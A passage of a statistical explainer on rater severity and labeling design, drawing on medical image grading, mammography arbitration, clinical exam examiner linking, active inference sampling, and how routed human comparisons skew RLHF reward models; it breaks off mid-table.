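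Other changes were a matter of convention. For a related condition, swelling at the center of the retina, some specialists had been flagging fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the center, while the protocol's limit was one. The panel also found that the standard definitions left some cases unclear, such as whether a photograph with many hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The three specialists agreed on finer rules, which they later described as more precise than everyday practice, though a different panel might have chosen different rules.

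Krause and colleagues also used the grades to test software, and the measured benefit of higher image resolution depended on which grades they used as the reference. Against the panel's final grades, raising the resolution increased the software's area under the curve for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against the specialists' majority vote, the gain was less than 0.01.

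At the lower resolution, a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less. Sharper images helped the software predict the panel's final grades, as they would if those grades depended on seeing such lesions. This is evidence, though not proof, that the discussions brought the grades closer to what the photographs show. A panel that habitually counted every doubtful speck as a microaneurysm would produce the same result. Krause and colleagues had also tuned the software on 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded by the same procedure, so it may have learned some of the procedure's conventions.

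The adjudicated grades are therefore better than a majority vote at finding lesions that individual graders overlook, but where the definitions don't settle a case, they reflect one panel's conventions. They may also contain mistakes that all three specialists made at first, since the panel discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed. An outside measurement would help, and Krause and colleagues suggest adding optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina's layers, to diagnose the swelling more reliably.

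The training data also came from different pools of graders. Some photographs had grades from a screening network and others from ophthalmologists the researchers had recruited. Krause and colleagues trained the software to predict a separate grade for each source rather than merging the grades into one label, so differences in strictness between the pools need not be mistaken for differences between eyes.

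### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening data include biopsy results for many patients, which chest X-ray datasets usually lack. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. If only one wants to recall her for more tests, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) analyzed a year of records from 33 centers, covering 805,206 women.

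| Who decides | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| First reader alone | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 6.19% |
| Both readers, with arbitration of disagreements | 4.08% |

Screening found 7,055 cancers, and in 627 of these only the second reader had wanted to recall the woman. Double reading with arbitration therefore found about 10% more cancers than the first reader alone would have, while recalling fewer women.

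The records don't allow a fair comparison of first and second readers. Of the women whom only the second reader flagged, 5.4% had cancer, compared with 16.8% of those whom the first reader flagged. This difference doesn't show that second readers raise more false alarms, because the first reader's group includes all the obvious cancers, which both readers flagged, while the second reader's group contains only women whom the first reader had cleared. If the two readers had swapped roles, the percentages for each role might have been much the same. In some centers the second reader can also see the first reader's decision, so the two opinions aren't always independent.

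The arbitrators are even harder to assess. They sent home about 17,000 women whom at least one reader had wanted to recall. These women had no biopsy, so a cancer that the arbitrators dismissed would be found only if it caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening. Such a mistake can't be distinguished from a correct decision in the year's records. Biopsies show how often the arbitrators were right to recall a woman, but checking their decisions not to recall requires long follow-up.

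### PERFORMS

The UK also tests its mammogram readers on shared cases. In a scheme called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), readers across the country examine the same sets of 60 difficult cases, and the organizers know which women had cancer. Since everyone reads the same mammograms, harder cases can't explain why one reader misses more cancers than her colleagues, and the organizers can measure strictness and accuracy separately.

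Chen and colleagues (2023) report results for 552 readers on two of these sets in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme*. On average, the readers caught 90% of the cancers and correctly cleared 76% of the normal breasts. In the English screening records, by contrast, about 97% of the women without a detected cancer were not recalled.

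Readers clearly flag far more on the test than in screening, although the comparison is rough because PERFORMS scores each breast and the screening records count women after arbitration. The test cases are harder, and readers know that many contain a cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has one in a normal clinic. They also know that no patient will suffer from a wrong answer. A reader's strictness on the test is therefore a poor estimate of her strictness at work. The ranking of readers may carry over better, but the test can't show this because everyone takes it under the same artificial conditions.

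### Near-random assignment in emergency departments

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, compared radiologists' routine diagnoses of pneumonia from chest X-rays at hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Each scan goes to a radiologist who happens to be on duty, so the choice of radiologist is close to random among patients who arrive at the same hospital at similar times. About the same share of each radiologist's patients should then have pneumonia.

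An invented example shows why random assignment helps. Radiologists A and B each read scans from 1,000 patients. A diagnoses pneumonia in 120 and misses 10 cases, which are discovered when the patients return. B diagnoses 160 and misses 15. If patients are assigned randomly and 100 in each group have pneumonia, 30 of A's diagnoses and 75 of B's are wrong. If the hospital sends B sicker patients, more of them could have pneumonia, and fewer of B's diagnoses would be wrong.

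| Radiologist | Patients with pneumonia | Caught | False alarms | Diagnosed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 10 |
| B, random assignment | 100 | 85 | 75 | 160 | 15 |
| B, sicker patients | 146 | 131 | 29 | 160 | 15 |

In the first case, B catches fewer of the sick patients than A and raises more false alarms, so B is less skilled. In the second, B catches 90% of the sick and wrongly diagnoses about 3% of the healthy, the same rates as A. The diagnoses and misses are the same in both cases, so we can tell the cases apart only if we know how patients reached B.

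Random assignment also lets researchers separate skill from strictness. If radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that those who diagnosed more tended to miss more cases, as B does, so radiologists must also differ in skill. They estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Based on their model, they also suggest that less skilled radiologists diagnose more readily on purpose, because they are less sure of what they see and missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

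That finding implies that adjusting labels for severity alone can increase missed diagnoses. An analyst who saw that B diagnosed more pneumonia than A might lower B's diagnosis rate to match A's, which would make B miss even more patients. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu find that improving radiologists' skill would do more good than imposing a common threshold.

A missed case counts only if the patient comes back and receives a diagnosis, and no record shows which diagnoses were false alarms. The researchers therefore have to estimate how many patients really had pneumonia, and random assignment only narrows the range of possible answers. The 39% also depends on their model of how radiologists decide. Still, unlike in PERFORMS, these radiologists were treating real patients and did not know they were being compared.

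### Newer datasets with more readers

Radiologists disagree about chest X-rays often enough that it matters who reads which scan. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists independently read 500 test scans from CheXpert, a large American dataset. All five saw atelectasis on 32 scans and none did on 200, so they disagreed on the other 268. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two radiologists who re-read 120 scans from CheXpert and 120 from another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. In 40 of their 47 disagreements, one accepted the disease in the existing label and the other saw nothing or couldn't make it out. These disagreements are mostly about whether the disease is present, so a stricter or less observant reader would change how common it appears to be.

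Labels can also depend on which section of the radiologist's report they come from. Many datasets take their labels from these reports, which have one section for detailed findings and another for the overall impression. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels from the two sections of the same reports and found a kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though the same radiologist had written both sections. If one radiologist's labels came from findings and another's from impressions, an analyst comparing the two could mistake the effect of the section for a difference in the radiologists' severity.

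A recent dataset from the Radiological Society of North America spreads the work much more evenly than VinDr-CXR did. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries for the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Three radiologists read each of 1,000 scans. Each radiologist could choose how many scans to review, up to 300, so no one could contribute more than a tenth of the 3,000 readings. They could not choose which scans to review. The platform presented them in random order, so a reader who worked more did not get easier or harder scans. This design should connect the readers through shared scans well enough to compare them.

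The radiologists marked whether they agreed with a list of findings that a language model had extracted from the original reports. They may have accepted findings they would not have come up with themselves, in which case agreement between two radiologists would partly reflect the list both had seen. However, the majority disagreed with at least part of the list on 619 of the 1,000 scans, so they did not accept it uncritically. Individual radiologists' verdicts agreed with the majority's at a kappa of 0.622, which is somewhat inflated because each radiologist's own vote counts toward the majority.

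The final benchmark leaves out most of the scans on which the experts disagreed with the list or with one another. Wei and colleagues kept only the 381 scans on which at least two of three radiologists fully accepted the list, then chose 200 of them, favoring rare diseases and scans with several findings. They released 100 and held back the other 100 for the society's own tests of AI models. Random assignment makes the 3,000 readings useful for studying the readers, but neither half of the benchmark can be used to measure how radiologists or software perform on the contested scans.

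Having few readings per person also makes it hard to learn each reader's strengths. Collab-CXR is a public dataset in which up to ten radiologists read each of 324 chest X-rays, with and without help from AI. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses it to train a router that decides whether software, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI help should handle each case. Different images had different combinations of readers, and modeling the radiologists separately would have required ten routers, each with much less data. Sun and colleagues therefore averaged the radiologists into one imaginary expert.

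The system sent 38.2% of cases to this expert and got 97.5% of labels right, compared with 91.9% for the expert alone and 92.3% for the expert with AI help. In a hospital, those cases would go to one particular radiologist, who may be weak on diseases that several radiologists handle well on average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that pooling smooths over such differences. Pooling also removes the information needed to tell whether the router is sending a case to the right person.

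## Assigning items so that raters can be compared

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. A team still planning its labeling can choose which raters will label the same items and occasionally assign items at random instead of using the router. Both measures cost money, so the team needs to know how much each extra label contributes.

### Five rating designs

Suppose ten raters have 100 items to label, and each rating equals the item's location minus the rater's severity plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give the standard error of the estimated severity gap between two raters, first for the most closely linked pairs and then for the least closely linked.

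| Design | Who labels what | Labels | Closest raters | Farthest raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | All ten raters label every item | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nested | Five fixed pairs, each with its own 20 items | 200 | 0.32 | No estimate |
| Chained | Raters 1 and 2 share ten items, raters 2 and 3 the next ten, and so on back to rater 1 | 200 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Rotating (spiral) | Two raters per item, with partners changing so that every pair shares about two items | 200 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
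| Common linking set | All ten raters label the same ten items and split the other 90 | 190 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The nested design allows good comparisons between partners but none between raters in different pairs. A strict router produces the same design, with two large panels instead of five pairs. Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer (2001), in *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation*, simulated crossed, nested and spiral designs for exams. Crossing gave the least bias, as they expected. Nesting biased the ability estimates of examinees judged by the most extreme raters, while the spiral designs were surprisingly robust. In a labeling pipeline, those examinees would correspond to hard items that all go to one unusually strict reviewer.

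In a chain, errors add up from link to link. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* describes a long chain in which 99 raters each judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first, which closed the chain into a ring. This design connects all the raters, but if they rated a single criterion with a noise standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap between raters on opposite sides of the ring would have a standard error of about 5. Rating each sample on several criteria, as these raters did, reduces the error, but it still accumulates.

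DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared similar arrangements with two raters per examinee and found a small difference in the opposite direction. Standard errors were slightly higher when each rater shared one examinee with each of many colleagues than when each rater shared many examinees with two colleagues. If these standard errors came from the Facets program, whose standard errors do not reflect even complete disconnection, they may leave out the error that builds up along a chain.

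When most examinees had only one rater, DeMars and colleagues got the smallest standard errors by having all raters score a common linking set. With linear ratings, a common set and a perfectly balanced rotation are equally precise for the same number of extra labels. Second labels on 90 items, spread evenly over the 45 pairs of raters, would also give a standard error of 0.45. With a common set, however, the team can choose which items to include and doesn't need raters to follow a complicated rota. The rotation gives second opinions on 90 items instead of ten.

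### How large a linking set must be

Suppose raters A and B, with severities a and b, both rate an item at location x. Their ratings are x − a and x − b, each with its own noise of variance s². Subtracting B's rating from A's leaves b − a plus the difference of two noises, which has variance 2s². Averaging over m shared items divides that variance by m, so

standard error of the severity gap = √(2s²/m)

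If s is 1, the standard error is 0.2 with 50 shared items and 0.1 with 200. Halving the error always takes four times as many items.

Pass-or-fail labels carry less information. In an earlier example, examiners A and B both marked 100 essays and disagreed on 32 of them, 24 in one direction and 8 in the other. The estimated gap of 1.10 logits therefore has a standard error of √(1/24 + 1/8), or 0.41. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 420 essays marked by both examiners.

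Comparing whole panels takes fewer items because noise also averages out over raters. If ten specialists and ten generalists all rate the same 50 items, the standard error of the gap between the two panels is 0.06. That figure applies only to those 20 people. If severities within each pool have a standard deviation of 0.5, sampling ten raters from each adds an error of about 0.22 to the estimated gap between the pools. More items won't reduce that error, so to predict how new hires will compare, the team needs more raters in the exercise.

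An error in the estimated gap doesn't average out across the adjusted labels. If the estimate is 0.2 too high, 10,000 adjusted labels will all be off by 0.2, and so will their mean. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated sparse rating networks and varied the size, location and model fit of the linking set. Estimates for examinees and tasks barely changed. Estimates for raters were also fairly robust, but more sensitive to a smaller linking set, which matters here because the linking set is meant to measure rater severity.

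### What belongs in the set

The linking set must include hard items, since a specialist may be stricter than other raters only on those. Measuring such a difference takes a larger set than measuring the overall gap between two raters. With 100 easy and 100 hard linking items, for example, the standard error is 0.1 for the overall gap but 0.2 for the difference between the gap on hard items and the gap on easy ones.

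Very easy items are also inefficient for comparing raters on pass-or-fail labels because raters seldom disagree about them. For two equally severe raters, the standard error of the estimated difference in severity is 0.28 logits with 100 shared items at the pass mark and 0.67 logits with 100 shared items three logits above it.

*Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford and Wolfe, 2000) tested different kinds of linking items in the Test of Spoken English. All the raters in a scoring session rated six benchmark tapes in addition to their usual tapes, and the analysis then used smaller selections of the six. Every selection connected the raters, but high-scoring tapes gave the most stable links and low-scoring tapes the least stable. Tapes of uneven performances, which were harder to rate, worked better than tapes of consistent ones. This supports including items that are hard to label, though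 the advantage of high-scoring tapes may be specific to this exam.

Raters shouldn't be able to tell linking items from ordinary ones, since people who know they are being tested may label differently, as the PERFORMS readers probably did. Linking items should therefore have the same queue, format and time limit as ordinary items. If a project's specialists see only hard items, an easy linking item will stand out. Regularly sending specialists a few easy items makes the easy linking items less conspicuous.

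The set also needs refreshing because raters remember or discuss items and because rater severity changes over time, which is why *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates it as a changing quantity. If the whole set were replaced at once and ratings then fell, it would be unclear whether the new items were worse or the whole panel had become stricter. Replacing a quarter of the set each month keeps enough old items to distinguish these explanations, as long as raters who are new to the old items label them too.

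### Linking examiners by video

Medical schools have tried linking sets under real conditions. In an objective structured clinical exam, students move around a circuit of stations, performing a task at each one, such as taking a history or examining a patient. A different examiner scores each station. Large schools run several circuits in parallel, and each student meets only one group of examiners, so students are nested within examiner groups.

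Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, linked eight such groups at Keele University in England. They filmed six of the 113 students at all 12 stations and asked each examiner to score four videos from the station they had examined. Of the 96 examiners, 73 took part. In a many-facet Rasch model, equally able students would have averaged 18.6 points out of 27 with the strictest group and 20.5 with the most lenient. That gap is 1.3 times the standard deviation of student ability. Adjusting for it changed 45 students' scores by 0.72 to 1.03 points. Between 1 and 18 students' pass or fail results would have changed, depending on the pass mark.

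Some examiners had time set aside in their exam schedule to score the videos, while others were asked to score them online afterwards. The two groups' scores did not differ detectably, but 90% of the first group took part, compared with 63% of the second. Similarly, labeling teams may get more raters to label linking items by putting them in the normal queue instead of sending them as a separate request.

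*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 126 students at two hospitals. The examiner group with the lowest raw average turned out to be the second most lenient of the eight, and the group with the second-highest raw average was the second strictest. Adjustment moved 27% of students by at least a tenth of the class ranking but changed only one pass-fail result. But examiners completed just 47% of the video scoring, and nobody scored the videos for one of the 16 stations, so some of these changes may be noise. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* found that adjustments based on two videos per station correlated at 0.85 with those based on four, and that the two-video adjustments depended on which videos the analysts used.

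Students' true scores aren't known in real exams, so there is no way to check whether adjusted scores are closer to them. In *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) therefore simulated exams in which they knew each student's true score. The table gives the results for 12 stations, four videos and 80% participation. In the simulations where the schools differed, the school with stricter examiners also had better students, so the schools' raw averages looked the same.

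| Difference in strictness between schools (% of scale) | Average error before adjustment (points) | Average error after adjustment (points) | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The error after adjustment is the same in every row. Adjusting replaces the error from differing severities with the error of the link, so it helps only when the link error is smaller. The square-root formula shows why adjusting fails to help in the top row. The random error in one score had a standard deviation of 2.35 points, so the gap between two examiners, estimated from four videos, has a standard error of √(2 × 2.35² ÷ 4), or 1.66 points. For groups of 12 examiners, the standard error falls to 0.48 at best. Individual severities had a standard deviation of 1.40, so two random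 groups of 12 would typically differ by only 0.57, which is little more than the standard error of the correction.

Adjustment did even worse when the link was weak. With two videos and half the examiners taking part, it increased the error by 22% when the schools did not differ. Yeates and McCray recommend using the videos to monitor examiners, and adjusting scores only if sites differ by about 10% of the scale or more. This threshold is cautious, since adjustment removed 17% of the error in the 5% row, although it added 6% in a longer exam with 18 stations. A labeling team can instead compare the estimated gap with its standard error, and adjust when the gap is several times larger.

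### Random exceptions to the router

In a linking set, a few chosen items each receive many labels. Alternatively, the router can make random exceptions across the whole workload. It sends each item to the other pool with a known probability and records that probability along with the label.

Suppose a router classes 8,000 of 10,000 answers as easy and sends them to generalists, and sends the other 2,000 to specialists. The team then picks a random 5% of each set and sends those answers to the other group of raters instead. Everyone rates on a ten-point scale.

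| Answers | Labeled by generalists | Their average | Labeled by specialists | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 easy | 7,600 | 7.0 | 400 | 6.8 |
| 2,000 hard | 100 | 5.0 | 1,900 | 4.5 |

The generalists' 7,700 ratings average 6.97 and the specialists' 2,300 average 4.90, a gap of 2.07 points. Most of it comes from the router. To remove that part, the analyst weights each rating by one over the probability that the item would go to that pool. A generalist's rating of a hard answer had a 5% chance of existing, so it gets a weight of 20 and stands in for 20 hard answers. A generalist's rating of an easy answer gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. The weighted average for generalists is

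(7,600 × 7.0 ÷ 0.95 + 100 × 5.0 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 10,000 = 6.60

The same calculation for specialists gives 6.34. If both pools had rated all 10,000 answers, the specialists' ratings would have been about 0.26 points lower, not 2.07.

The exceptions also show that the specialists are 0.2 points stricter on easy answers and 0.5 points stricter on hard ones. Because the exceptions were chosen at random, the 100 hard answers that went to generalists are no easier, on average, than the 1,900 that did not. But the exceptions can't show which pool's ratings are right.

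Large weights reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces this way of expressing the loss to the statistician Leslie Kish. His formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the generalists that is

10,000² ÷ (7,600 × 1.05² + 100 × 20²) ≈ 2,065

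The generalists' 7,700 labels give an average only as precise as about 2,065 evenly spread labels would, because it depends heavily on 100 of them. If item locations and noise each have a variance of 1 within each kind of answer, the standard error of the generalists' average is 0.031, compared with 0.016 for 7,700 labels spread evenly over the 10,000 answers. The table shows how the exception rate affects this precision.

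| Exception rate | Hard answers to generalists | Standard error of the severity gap on hard answers | Effective size of the generalists' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.32 | 481 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.15 | 2,065 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.11 | 3,462 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.08 | 5,000 |

A gap of 0.5 points would be hard to distinguish from zero at 1%, and at 0% weighting cannot recover the missing labels because no weight exists for them.

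The recorded probability of assigning an item to a rater has to match the actual probability. If specialists can skip easy items, the chance that an easy item gets a specialist's label falls below the recorded 5% and varies by item. The software should therefore also log refusals and manual reassignments.

### Choosing the probabilities item by item

The exception rate need not be the same for all items. Recent work in statistics sets a separate probability for each, usually to decide which of a machine's labels a person should check. In the method of Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, a model predicts every label, and people label a random sample that includes more of the items on which the model is uncertain. Each sampled item then contributes

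prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of sampling

to the estimated average, and every other item contributes its prediction. Suppose the model gives an answer a score of 0.9, a human would give it 0, and the sampling probability is 10%. Nine times out of ten the item contributes 0.9, and one time in ten it contributes 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = −8.1. The average of these is 0, the human's score, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is.

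In the example, a probability of 1% would make the rare contribution −89.1, and one such item could distort the whole estimate. The most efficient rule samples each item in proportion to the model's expected error, but a confident model can be wrong. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling, by default half and half when they update the model during labeling. With a budget of 10% of the items, no item's probability then falls much below 5%. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimate how much uniform sampling to mix in. On survey data from the Pew Research Center, sampling by a poorly trained model's uncertainty was less precise than sampling uniformly, while their mixture was more precise than either.

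In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues applied the idea to text, using GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own labels. They measured how much combining 500 human labels with the model's labels increased the effective sample size.

| Quantity estimated | People label items chosen by model confidence | People label items chosen uniformly |
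|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

The comparison makes confidence-based sampling look somewhat better than it is, because that method also adjusted how much it relied on the model's labels, while the uniform method always relied on them fully. Full reliance can reduce precision. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) sampled 10% of items uniformly and found that adding a raw AI judge's predictions for HelpSteer3's code comparisons cut the effective sample size by 40% compared with using the human labels alone.

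Using no human labels was worse still. GPT-4o's labels alone gave an effect in the wrong direction, even in the global-warming task, where they agreed most with human labels.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give every item a fixed minimum probability of human audit. A team can check its results continuously and stop once they are precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a target precision, while the best alternative needed about 1,100.

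These methods randomize whether a person labels an item but not which person labels it, and they treat the human label as correct. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that human labels are biased and that annotators may need parameters of their own. If only specialists check items, the result estimates what specialists would say about every item. To compare pools of raters, the software must randomize between them and log a probability for each. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) randomly assigns each item to one of three label types, with probabilities that minimize the estimate's variance for a given expected cost. A router could choose between pools of raters in the same way.

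Some quantities depend on pairs of items, such as how often a pool of raters ranks two answers in the same order as a model does. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the weighting to these quantities. Small labeling probabilities are more damaging for pairs because they multiply. If two items each have a 5% chance of being labeled, independently of each other, the chance that both are labeled is 0.25%, and the pair needs a weight of 400.

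### What exceptions cost

Suppose specialists are right on 80% of hard items and generalists on 60%, as in the example of the expert and the novice. Sending all 2,000 hard items to specialists then yields 400 more correct labels than sending them to generalists. Swapping 5% of those items to generalists loses 20 of the 400. In the medical-abstract experiment of Yang and colleagues, giving experts difficult abstracts instead of random ones raised F1 by about two points, so a 5% exception rate might have lowered it by roughly a tenth of a point.

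A team can avoid even that loss by having both a specialist and a generalist label the hard item and using the specialist's label in the project. In medicine this may be the only acceptable design, since no hospital should give a difficult scan only to a novice in order to compare raters. Comparing two labels on the same item also cancels the item's location, which makes the comparison more precise when locations vary more than noise does.

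The cost of overlap depends on which pool adds the extra labels. If a generalist's label costs $1 and a specialist's $5, the routed project costs $18,000. Adding generalist labels to 5% of the hard items costs $100. Adding specialist labels to 5% of the easy items costs $2,000, though the two pools probably differ least on those items. It would be better to add generalist labels to 20% of the hard items and specialist labels to 1% of the easy ones. That costs $800, or about 4% of the budget, and estimates the gap between the pools with a standard error of 0.07 on hard items and 0.16 on easy ones. Adding labels to 5% of each kind would cost $2,100 and give standard errors of 0.14 on hard items and 0.07 on easy ones.

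With exceptions on this scale, a project can compare the two pools but not the individuals in them. If 50 generalists share the 400 extra labels, each contributes eight, and an estimate of one person's severity from eight labels has a standard error of at least 0.5. To adjust for individual raters, the project also needs a common linking set.

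## What a reward model learns from routed comparisons

Chatbot developers often ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt rather than grade each one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers to prompts, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparing answers removes one of the rater effects described so far, but routing can still distort the reward model's scores.

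### From comparisons to rewards

Reward models typically use the Bradley–Terry model. As *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) sets it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

In other words, the log-odds of preferring A equal the score of A minus the score of B.

To build the reward models for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took an existing language model and added a layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training shows the model many pairs and adjusts it to reduce

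loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose)

If a reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts a 73% chance that the rater chooses the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose that answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Over many similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose that answer. If 62% of raters prefer the better answer, the gap between the scores settles at about 0.5, because ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38) ≈ 0.5.

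Nothing in this loss refers to the rater. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) points out that standard training pools all raters' comparisons and drops their identities.

### What cancels and what remains

A severe rater thinks less of both answers, so severity cancels:

(score of A − severity) − (score of B − severity) = score of A − score of B

A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison even if the severe raters receive all the hard prompts. It also cancels if one rater marks both answers separately and the analyst subtracts one mark from the other, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) does with HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. It would not cancel if different raters had marked the two answers.

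Other habits remain. Raters differ in how consistently they pick the better answer, in whether they favor the answer shown first, and in their taste for features such as length. With all three, the model becomes

log-odds of choosing the first answer = c × (score of first − score of second) + b + t × (length of first − length of second)

Here c is the rater's consistency, b is position bias and t is taste for length. Formatting or any other feature would need its own term, like the one for length. Suppose a rater has a consistency of 1, a position bias of 0.3 and a taste for length of 0.2 per hundred words. If the first answer is better by 0.5 and is 200 words longer, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2. The rater chooses the first answer 77% of the time, compared with 62% on quality alone.

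Showing the answers in random order mostly corrects for position bias, but some of the bias then looks like inconsistency. With a score gap of 1 and a position bias of 1, a rater picks the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, about the same as for an unbiased rater with a consistency of 0.8. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) therefore counts consistency across orders as part of a rater's reliability.

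Position bias can also differ between pools. In HelpSteer3, the code comparisons favor the first answer by an average of 0.128 points on a scale from −3 to 3, which is small but more than six standard errors from zero. Comparisons in the other three topics favor the second answer very slightly. Wang and colleagues say that such biases may come from the annotators or from stronger models appearing more often in one position. Only the code pool judged code, so it is impossible to tell from the averages which explanation is right.

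### A clear pair or a careful rater

Consistency multiplies the score gap, and a comparison depends only on the product.

| Pair | True score gap | Rater consistency | Log-odds of choosing the better answer | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, careless raters | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Close pair, careful raters | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |

If careless raters see only the first kind of pair and careful raters see only the second, the two sets of comparisons look the same. Ordinary training then gives both kinds of pair a gap of 0.5, although the true gaps are 1 and 0.25. More comparisons from the same router won't help, for the same reason that GLAD could not separate rater ability from item easiness.

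Wang and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they cleaned HelpSteer3. For each pair, they kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. They reasoned that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Subjectivity is a property of the pair, while missing something is a property of the raters. The filter also raises the published agreement figures, so they are weak evidence that the pools were equally consistent.

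Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability with a confusion matrix, as Dawid and Skene did. Their model has no difficulty parameter for individual pairs, so it would give the careful and the careless raters in the table about the same reliability. They nonetheless write that the scores account for difficulty and so don't unfairly penalize a rater who received many ambiguous pairs.

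A single multiplier may also misdescribe carelessness, because it implies that even a careless rater gets very clear pairs right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) instead describes a rater who reports the opposite of their judgment with some fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.78 and a true gap of 4 as 2.05. Misclicks would therefore shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, whereas a low multiplier shrinks all gaps by the same proportion.

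### The expertise problem

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early account of how consistency varies with both the rater and the question. RLHF algorithms at the time treated all feedback as if it came from one person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let each rater's consistency depend on the pair being compared, so that each was reliable in one region and poor elsewhere. They tested this with four simulated raters on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk.

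| How the algorithm chose a rater | Final reward, pole balancing | Final reward, walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most consistent rater for each pair | 756 | 890 |

The gain in walking is large, but the pole-balancing result is less certain because the five runs of each method varied by more than 330 points. The second method also used each rater's exact consistency on every pair, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is not feasible to obtain with people.

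Their result is a good argument for routing, but the simulation left out much of what can go wrong. All four raters had the same goal and differed only in how reliably they judged progress toward it, so there was no personal taste for the algorithm to learn from a specialist. The specialists' areas were also laid out evenly, with the same peak consistency in each, whereas real specialists may be much more consistent in some subjects than in others.

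### Smaller rewards on some topics

Suppose a company sends physics prompts to raters with a consistency of 0.5 and cooking prompts to raters with a consistency of 2. On both topics, the true quality gap between the two answers is 1. The reward model learns a gap of 0.5 in physics and 2 in cooking. If each kind of rater had labeled half the comparisons on each topic, it would have learned a gap of 1.11 on both.

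The size of the gap matters when the company trains its chatbot. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of each answer. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty prevents the chatbot from collapsing onto a narrow set of answers. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

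new log-odds of the better answer = old log-odds + reward gap ÷ β

The table assumes that the original chatbot gives the two answers equally often and that β is 0.5.

| Topic | Learned gap | Chatbot gives the better answer after training |
|---|---|---|
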